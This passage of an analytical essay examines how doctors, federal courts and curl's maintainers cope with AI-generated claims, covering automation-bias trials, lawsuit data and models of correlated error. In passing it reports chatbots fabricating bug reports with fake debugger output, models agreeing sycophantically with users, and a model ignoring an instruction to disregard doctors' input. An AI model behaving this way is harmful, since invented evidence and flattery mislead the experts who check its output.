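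Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperience may have protected the interns, because beginners reason step by step and notice details that conflict with the suggestion. But in most experiments with AI advice, less experienced doctors have been more easily misled.

### Right and wrong advice before chatbots

In *Do as AI say*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to read eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

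Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors did not. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, but radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors 38% better. Every doctor received advice on every case, so these figures combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The study classed 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors as susceptible because they were wrong on both cases that came with inaccurate advice. Some of them might have got those cases wrong without any advice.

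*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) included the missing comparison group. The trial is unusually close to the oversight chain because its cases came from real patients who had entered their own histories into a computer system in a Japanese hospital. The system turned each history into a summary and a list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose 16 cases, and the list omitted the correct diagnosis in half of them. Eleven doctors read the summaries with the lists, and 11 read only the summaries.

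Doctors' overall accuracy was almost the same with the lists (57.4%) as without them (56.3%). When the list contained the right diagnosis, doctors who saw it were right more often than those who did not (84.1% against 72.7%), and when it lacked the right diagnosis, they were right less often (30.7% against 38.6%). Neither difference was statistically significant in this small trial, but they illustrate how lists can help in some cases and harm in others while average accuracy barely changes.

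*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a second analysis of the trial, measured how many of the doctors' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70.2% among doctors who saw the list and 55.1% among those who did not, so the list probably influenced about 15% of the diagnoses. Most interns said they read the list before thinking of their own diagnoses, while most of the more senior doctors formed a view first. Interns also made more errors of commission, defined as giving only wrong diagnoses from the AI's list, with a rate of 25.0% of cases compared with 9.4% for the most senior group. Reading the list first may explain part of this gap, but senior doctors also know more medicine.

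The largest effects come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
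| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions may have contributed by giving them good reason to trust the product. A doctor whose patients bring several sound answers from chatbots may similarly become less careful about the next one.

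### Wrong advice from language models

Recent trials have tested doctors with errors that researchers planted in a language model's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

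Doctors who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The comparison group had correct AI advice, so the trial does not show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

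In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors, nearly all qualified dermatologists, to answer 16 questions each without help. After each answer, the doctor saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it and could then revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after revision. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

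These doctors had formed a view before they saw the AI's advice, which gave them some protection. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no source supporting the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing sources, so confusing literature on some questions could have misled both the AI and the doctor. Still, the pattern suggests that adding sources to an answer does not by itself make errors easier to catch. The same seems true of explanations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A patient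 who brings a chatbot's answer with references may therefore be more persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. If the patient instead retells the answer from memory, the doctor has less reason to believe it but also no source to check.

Less experienced doctors may gain the most from good suggestions and lose the most from bad ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the models greatly reduced the gains.

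### From a written case to a real patient

All of these trials used written cases or images, so the doctors could not question a patient. In a consultation, a doctor can ask when the pain began, examine the patient and order a test, any of which might expose an error. But the doctors in the trials usually had a full description of the case, which included the evidence against a wrong suggestion. A real patient may give the doctor the same partial story they gave the chatbot.

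Doctors may also be more sceptical of an answer that a patient brings than of a tool that a researcher or hospital provides. But a doctor can reject a tool's advice without disappointing anyone, and the antidepressant trial showed how strongly a patient's request can influence a decision. These differences could raise or lower the share of errors that doctors miss, so the experiments with AI advice cannot show how many they would miss when a patient brings them. The experiments do show that medical knowledge, and even training in AI, is not enough for doctors to reliably catch most errors.

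The experiments remain relevant as models improve. Researchers planted many of the errors, so those trials measure how doctors respond to wrong answers, not how often models give them. Current models should give fewer wrong answers, but nobody has shown that doctors are better at spotting the ones that remain.

### Errors in drafted replies

Doctors can also miss errors when their only task is to check a text before they send it. The PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had put an error in each of four replies. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor "sent" at least one reply containing an error.

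According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word, or seven to nine doctors for each draft. At least four others must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

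*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real-world hospital pilots of such tools used few of the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulation shows that doctors can edit a draft without finding its errors. A doctor may shorten a reply or make it friendlier without checking the medical content.

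Unlike a relayed claim, the drafts came from the doctors' own software and answered someone else's question. They are most relevant when patients send a chatbot's suggestion in writing. The doctor then has to assess a fluent text in little time, with nobody in the room to question.

### What the AI label changes

Doctors tend to think less of a colleague who relies on AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to read about a doctor who recommended a new medicine to a patient with diabetes. The researchers randomly varied whether the doctor used no AI, used it to verify a decision or used it as the main decision-making tool. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 without AI, 4.99 with AI for verification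 and 3.79 with AI as the main tool.

On average, the clinicians rated AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, and a version customised for their own institution as more useful. They seem to have objected to what using AI implied about the doctor. The 276 clinicians were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, so the averages may not represent the whole hospital system, but random assignment makes the differences between the three groups more reliable.

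If doctors judge patients in the same way, they may take a correct claim less seriously when the patient says "ChatGPT suggested this." A patient can avoid this by presenting the claim as their own idea, but if the claim is wrong, the doctor then has no reason to suspect the kinds of mistake that chatbots make.

The AI label could also make a claim more persuasive to the doctor through automation bias, and a machine's diagnosis may carry more weight than a patient's hunch. Doctors do not always welcome knowledgeable patients. Chen and colleagues note that Currie found that doctors responded less politely to patients who showed more knowledge.

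Gaube's experiment is a reason for caution about both possibilities, because the AI label lowered radiologists' opinion of the advice without significantly changing their accuracy. Doctors' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. A doctor could speak dismissively of a patient's chatbot and still anchor on its suggestion. Telling the doctor that the suggestion came from a chatbot would still help, because it gives the doctor a reason to ask for the full answer, but it would not automatically protect against a wrong answer.

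### Doctors who ask an AI of their own

A doctor who is unsure about a patient's claim can ask an AI about it, but access alone may not help much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored or failed to obtain much of the useful information it could have provided.

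Doctors did better with a system designed for collaboration. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American doctors on the same cases. The system compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own and set out the evidence for and against each. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% without AI. The order made no significant difference overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, so anchoring on the AI's advice can help when that advice is good.

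In the same trial, the AI could anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. When doctors entered their own diagnoses along with the case, all three appeared in the AI's supposedly independent answer in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's input, but it did not always do so. They noticed the problem after the trial and checked only 58 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

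If a doctor asks an AI "My patient thinks this is gallstones, could that be right?", the reply could agree because of the wording of the question, and the doctor might take it as independent support for the patient's claim. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* offers some evidence of a related problem. The accuracy of six models fell markedly when a simulated patient described the case in a biased way, while an unbiased conversation changed accuracy by no more than six points compared with a single question. The British trial found that simulated patients behave differently from real ones, so the size of the effect may differ with real patients.

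Several AIs can still usefully check another AI's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six AI recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors had AI training. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (margin of error about six points).

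The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It also used cases written in advance. If a doctor instead types in a patient's account that omits an important symptom, all three models will be missing that information and may approve the same wrong diagnosis.

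## Do courts and software projects show the same pattern?

Nobody has counted how many patients bring a chatbot's claim to a doctor, so medical research gives only a rough idea of how much work these claims create. Courts and software projects have better records, since courts log every filing and some projects publish the security reports they receive along with the maintainers' verdicts. People in these fields also tend to paste a model's text instead of retelling it, though they usually leave out the prompt.

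### More people suing without a lawyer

Americans can go to federal court without a lawyer, but few used to try because the procedure is hard. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total for almost twenty years, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Their number averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

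Plaintiffs account for the growth. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled to 39,167, while the number with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The self-represented share rose most in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. It hardly changed in areas such as patents and securities fraud, which demand sustained expertise. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if AI had made complaints easier to write.

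The average self-represented case also generates more activity. Docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) in a case's first 180 days rose from an average of 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, or 38%. Across all self-represented cases, entries in the first 180 days rose 158% per court, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 divided by 1.38). Cases with lawyers also became busier, by 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

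Docket entries are a rough measure of judges' work, since a routine scheduling notice counts the same as a long motion. Self-represented cases also took no longer to finish than before the pandemic. But only Congress can add federal judges, so the existing judges and their staff had time to spare, worked more or gave each filing less attention. If they gave each filing less attention, courts may have become a weaker check without any change in how long cases took.

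Outcomes changed modestly among self-represented cases that finished within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before chatbots arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. These figures do not suggest an influx of much weaker cases.

Shah and Levy looked for AI directly by running a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI, because the sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote and probably has too few from people without lawyers.

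The share may be higher in state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data cannot show that AI brought these people to court. Filings began to rise in 2021, after a pandemic dip and before ChatGPT existed. American household debt has since grown to $18.8 trillion, and people who fall behind often get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The federal government also retreated from enforcement in 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's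 Civil Rights Division lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies had to sue for themselves.

Shah and Levy write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect", because everyone gained access to the models at the same time, which left no comparison group. They rely instead on the timing of the increase, the kinds of lawsuit that grew and how widely the increase spread. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT, which a local policy change could not explain.

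The rival explanations don't fully fit the evidence either. Debt mostly brings people to court as defendants, but the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* also found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If poverty were driving the rise, one would expect that share to grow. The retreat from enforcement could explain the large jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, before the administration changed. AI probably explains part of the rise, but nobody yet knows how much.

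Georgetown Law also distrusts the AI detector, partly because its published benchmark did not include legal text and such tools can mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. Shah and Levy's own sample resolves much of this concern, since the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 legal complaints, too few to explain a rate of 18%. The sample can't show how much AI text the detector misses.

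One could also object to the word "burden", which Shah and Levy use throughout. Georgetown Law points out that self-represented people now lose less often and settle more often, so at least some of the extra cases may deserve a court's time. This is a fair point about the cases' value, but they still add work, because a judge has to read good complaints as well as bad ones.

### Complaints that cite more law

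Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others in a sample of 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants, all in civil rights cases or suits under various other federal statutes. Of the 12,451 that could be matched to court records, 7,284 date from before ChatGPT's release and 5,167 from after it. The study classed a complaint as likely AI-written if it scored above a threshold based on three features of style (even sentence length, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse). Among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

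| Freely written complaints after ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. The difference in wins could easily be chance, since 6.4% is only three of 47 judgments, but the gap in dismissals is harder to attribute to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models are good at producing fluent text full of citations but less good at what a federal complaint needs most, a specific account of facts that makes the claim plausible. Only the plaintiff can supply those facts, and users in the British medical trial often left important ones out.

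Another possible explanation is that AI encourages people to bring weaker cases. Language models tend to agree with their users (researchers call this sycophancy), so someone with a marginal grievance may come to believe they have a strong claim. The data cannot separate these explanations.

The gap in dismissal rates may also shrink as slower cases finish. The outcome figures cover only finished cases, and the flagged share rose steadily through 2025, so flagged cases are newer on average. The new cases that have already finished are the ones that ended quickly, often in a dismissal. Even if the gap is real, it is consistent with the nearly stable outcomes that Shah and Levy found. Flagged complaints were about a sixth of the finished cases, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

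The extra citations do not seem to have persuaded judges. The dermatologists were less resistant, giving up right answers more readily when an AI's sources seemed to support its answer. But the court records show who won, not who should have won, so they can't be used to measure how often an AI-written argument misled a judge.

### Junk reports at curl

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A small team of maintainers checks every report of a security flaw. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people more than $100,000 in total for reporting 87 vulnerabilities that the maintainers confirmed.

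The maintainers confirmed more than 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg gave similar figures, from one report in six down to one in 20 or 30.

One report from May 2025 claimed that curl could be attacked in a new way through HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's basic protocol. It included a demonstration and debugger output, and Stenberg spent far too long on it. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the output was fake.

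Asking the reporter for details often made things worse, because the chatbot wrote the answer too, with an apology and a new story. The maintainers were then talking to "a proxy for a bot", as Brockmeier puts it. Unlike a patient with a chatbot's diagnosis, who can at least say where it hurts, a reporter who doesn't understand the code has nothing to add to what the model wrote.

AI was not the only cause of the decline. In July 2025, when curl was getting about two reports a week, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of the year's reports as "AI slop." He also complained of "human slop," though he suspected that AI was behind much of that too. By late December, AI was involved in nearly all the reports. *Daniel's week* of December 27 (Stenberg, 2025) describes a week with nine reports, of which the maintainers confirmed one. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and one report that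 week or shortly before ran to 736 lines.

The project closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, hoping that people would stop sending in guesses once it no longer paid for reports. It also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, found GitHub unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### More valid reports and more work

The reports were much better from March onward. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them. Nearly all the reporters had used AI.

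The end of the bounty may have discouraged some bad reports, but Stenberg credits better models. When someone asked on social media why the quality had jumped, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed the trend were the most likely to answer, but the end of curl's bounty cannot explain the same trend at Firefox.

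To see how this affected the maintainers' workload, suppose they received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and 200 over an equally long period after March 2026.

| | 2025 | From March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | under 5 | about 31 |
| Reports that are not vulnerabilities | over 95 | about 169 |

Precision, the share of claims that are correct, at least tripled. The number of valid reports rose at least sixfold, or about ninefold if the earlier rate was one in 30. But the maintainers had to read about 74 more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, because the total grew faster than the error rate fell.

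Many of those 169 reports were still useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says about 43% of 2026 reports described "just a bug", a real fault with no security risk. That would be 86 of the 200, which leaves about 83 that described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. In 2025, up to about 95 of every 100 reports may have been worthless, although some of them must have described real bugs. The number of worthless reports may therefore have stayed about the same or fallen while the total doubled.

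A valid report also takes more work than a false one. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. If rejecting a report took one hour and dealing with a real vulnerability took ten (both invented figures), the workload would rise from about 145 hours to 479, and more than half of the increase would come from valid reports.

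Better models can therefore increase an expert's workload even as they make fewer mistakes, because more people find it worthwhile to submit claims and the expert can rule out fewer of them at a glance. In curl's case, the extra work makes the software safer for its users.

### A month without reports

The number of reports kept growing. In May, Stenberg wrote that more than one was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he spent almost all his time on them. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he was worried about his team.

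In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports. Within days they felt relieved and returned to work they had neglected, such as reviewing new features. But the break did not reduce the number of flaws left to find. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22, including one of high severity. In April he had expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the maintainers had confirmed 81.

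On 26 October the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read the same discussions, which gives them a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepted that risk because the maintainers were close to their limit. He also reported that junk reports had practically disappeared and that the difficulty now was the large number of good ones.

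In November, Anthropic scanned curl's code with its own AI system at the project's request and emailed the maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one suggested a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share regardless of the reports' quality.

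In this case, the maintainers received the model's full findings without a lay intermediary, in many cases with a suggested fix. They still had 41 real problems to deal with, and eleven remained open when Stenberg wrote about the scan. Good provenance can save an expert from guessing what a model's output was, but the expert still needs time to check it.

### How these fields differ from medicine

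Some of the people who send reports to curl are experts. Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw, and Stenberg praised the report for its detail and for including a ready-made test environment in which anyone could reproduce the attack. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues, of which the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability by June 12 (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Curl's figures don't separate experts from amateurs. The rise in precision may therefore come partly from more skilled reporters, so it is not a reliable measure of how well lay people now relay an AI's claims.

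A maintainer can also often test a claim by running code, such as a program that a report says will crash curl. Writing such a program used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but AI now does it well, so claims that come with their own test are a promising remedy. A doctor, by contrast, may have to wait days for a test result, and a judge cannot rerun the events in a complaint.

Running the code can show that a fault exists, but the maintainers still have to decide whether anyone could exploit it. Many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg finds that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. This judgment still needs an expert, and it accounts for most of the claims that the maintainers turned down in the Anthropic scan.

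Some experts can also turn claims away more easily than others. Curl's maintainers banned people who sent junk, closed the bounty and took a month off. Stenberg has considered charging a small fee for each report, though he thinks it would be hard to run across borders. A doctor can't refuse a patient as easily, but can cut short a discussion of what the chatbot said.

Judges have the least freedom of the three. Federal courts can't simply decline to hear cases, and they must read self-represented people's filings generously, overlooking technical defects where they can. Shah and Levy say that current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so judges can't speed up their writing the way people filing cases can. If filings keep growing, the courts will have to find more staff, accept longer queues or spend less time on each case.

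## How do losses and errors add up along the chain?

Researchers have mostly measured the oversight chain one link at a time, in studies that used different people, models and tasks. A worked example can show how the losses might combine. Its starting figure comes from the British trial, but every figure introduced by "assume" or "suppose" is illustrative, so the results don't estimate how many errors reach real patients.

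### What the expert lets through

Suppose patients bring a doctor 100 possible conditions, of which about 39 are right and 61 are wrong, in line with the 38.7% precision of the final answers in the British trial. Assume that the doctor accepts 90% of the right ones as worth pursuing and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. About 35 right and 12 wrong conditions get through, so 74% of the accepted conditions are right. If the doctor is rushed and rejects only 60% of the wrong ones, about 25 of them get through and the share falls to 59%.

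The doctor's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds that a relayed condition is right are 38.7 to 61.3, or 0.63. The doctor's check multiplies them by the ratio of the acceptance rates for right and wrong conditions, 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, which gives odds of 2.84, or a 74% probability. A hurried check halves the multiplier to 2.25. Better chatbots and better-informed patients can make up for that, but they would have to double the odds before the check, which means raising the precision of the relayed conditions from 38.7% to about 56%.

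The assumed 80% may be generous, since doctors in several experiments let through more than a fifth of the wrong advice they saw. The evidence on haste is mixed. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants using a literature search system answered 41% of clinical questions correctly under high time pressure and 65% under low. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes an experiment in which doctors who felt they were falling behind worked faster and diagnosed less accurately, and two studies that did not find this. None of these results shows how often a rushed doctor accepts a patient's wrong claim, so the 60% is a guess.

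### What a fuller queue does

In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one expert handles them in turn, and the time each case takes varies randomly around an average. The mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is then:

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If an expert can handle 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive, a case takes 1 / (10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. With 9 arrivals it takes 60 minutes, and with 9.5 it takes two hours. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Going from 8 arrivals to 9 doubles the delay because it halves the expert's spare capacity. Going from 4 to 5 adds only two minutes, because the expert still has plenty of spare capacity.

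Longer cases increase the delay just as more cases do. An expert who can handle 10 cases an hour spends an average of six minutes on each. If checking what a chatbot wrote adds 40 seconds to each case, the expert can handle only 9 an hour, and 8 arrivals an hour then produce the same 60-minute delay, even though the number of patients hasn't risen.

The formula suits an inbox of patient messages or bug reports better than a clinic, where booked appointments spread out arrivals. It also assumes nobody gives up and goes elsewhere. The exact minutes matter less than the sharp rise in delay as the expert approaches full capacity.

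An expert can shorten the queue again by working faster. With 9 arrivals an hour, getting back to 30 minutes means handling 11 cases an hour, or spending about 33 seconds less on each. If every case contains one relayed condition and the faster pace lowers the rejection rate for wrong conditions from 80% to 60%, the expert accepts about 2.2 wrong conditions an hour, up from about 1.0. That drop is a strong assumption for half a minute's difference, but it shows how a 12.5% increase in cases could more than double the errors without changing the recorded waiting times.

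### When the second opinion repeats the mistake

The expert may instead ask a second AI about the patient's claim. Suppose that this model's errors are unrelated to those of the patient's model, that it misses 10% of wrong claims, and that the expert drops every claim it flags. Only about one of the careful doctor's 12 wrong conditions would then remain.

If the second model instead repeats the first model's mistake half the time and otherwise misses 10% as before, its miss rate becomes 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 55%.

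| Out of 100 relayed conditions | Careful expert | Hurried expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right conditions accepted | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong conditions accepted, no second model | 12 | 25 |
| Wrong conditions left by a second model with unrelated errors | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong conditions left by a second model that repeats half the mistakes | 7 | 13 |

The second opinion still removes almost half of the errors, but an expert who expects it to catch 90% may trust what remains too much. The table also leaves out cases where a second model would lead the expert to reject correct conditions.

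### How often models are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong about 0.5% of false claims if their errors are unrelated, and about 5% if the other model also makes every error the better model makes.

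If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, dividing the chance that both are wrong by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 55%. Assuming that a model repeats half of another's mistakes therefore means assuming an error correlation of 0.5, which we can compare with measured correlations.

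*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it on several benchmarks, with up to 67 models. The last column below applies each correlation to the assumed 10% error rate.

| Source and task | Error correlation | Chance that the second model is wrong when the first is |
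| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.25 | 33% |
| Chen, difficult exam questions | 0.38 | 44% |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.39 | 45% |
| Chen, mixture of easier benchmarks | 0.46 | 52% |
| Chen, competition mathematics | 0.53 | 58% |

The assumed figure of one half is therefore towards the upper end of what researchers have found. The last column is only a rough guide, because some of the models had error rates far above 10%. Kohli's models got about a third of the questions wrong, and a correlation measured on such hard questions may not hold for easier cases.

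Two models can also be wrong in different ways. A doctor who asks a second model the question afresh and gets a different wrong answer learns that at least one answer is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Multiplying Kohli's 45% by the 60% from the first leaderboard suggests that the second model would repeat the mistake in about 27% of cases, well below the 55% in the worked model.

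But doctors may not start afresh when they ask an AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all of the doctor's diagnoses much more often when the AI had seen them first. The overlap in recommended next steps also rose, from 24% of cases to 52%. These figures include both right and wrong suggestions, so they show that the AI's answer became less independent but don't measure how often it repeated an error. The benchmarks also gave every model the full question, whereas a doctor may pass on the same incomplete description that misled the patient's chatbot.

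Choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related.

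Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

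Pairwise correlations can understate how often models fail together. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen questions is a small number, but a medical study found a similar result. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three models on 200 radiology questions. All three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of the questions, so a doctor who compared their answers would have seen no disagreement.

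As AI models improve, a second model may become less likely to catch each remaining error. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Better models would still make fewer errors overall.

A second model can still help detect errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how far one model's answers to exam questions departed from a second model's predictions. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer departed further 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead identified the wrong answer 59% of the time. They tested only small models, which may share fewer errors than the strongest models do.

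### The doctor's own errors

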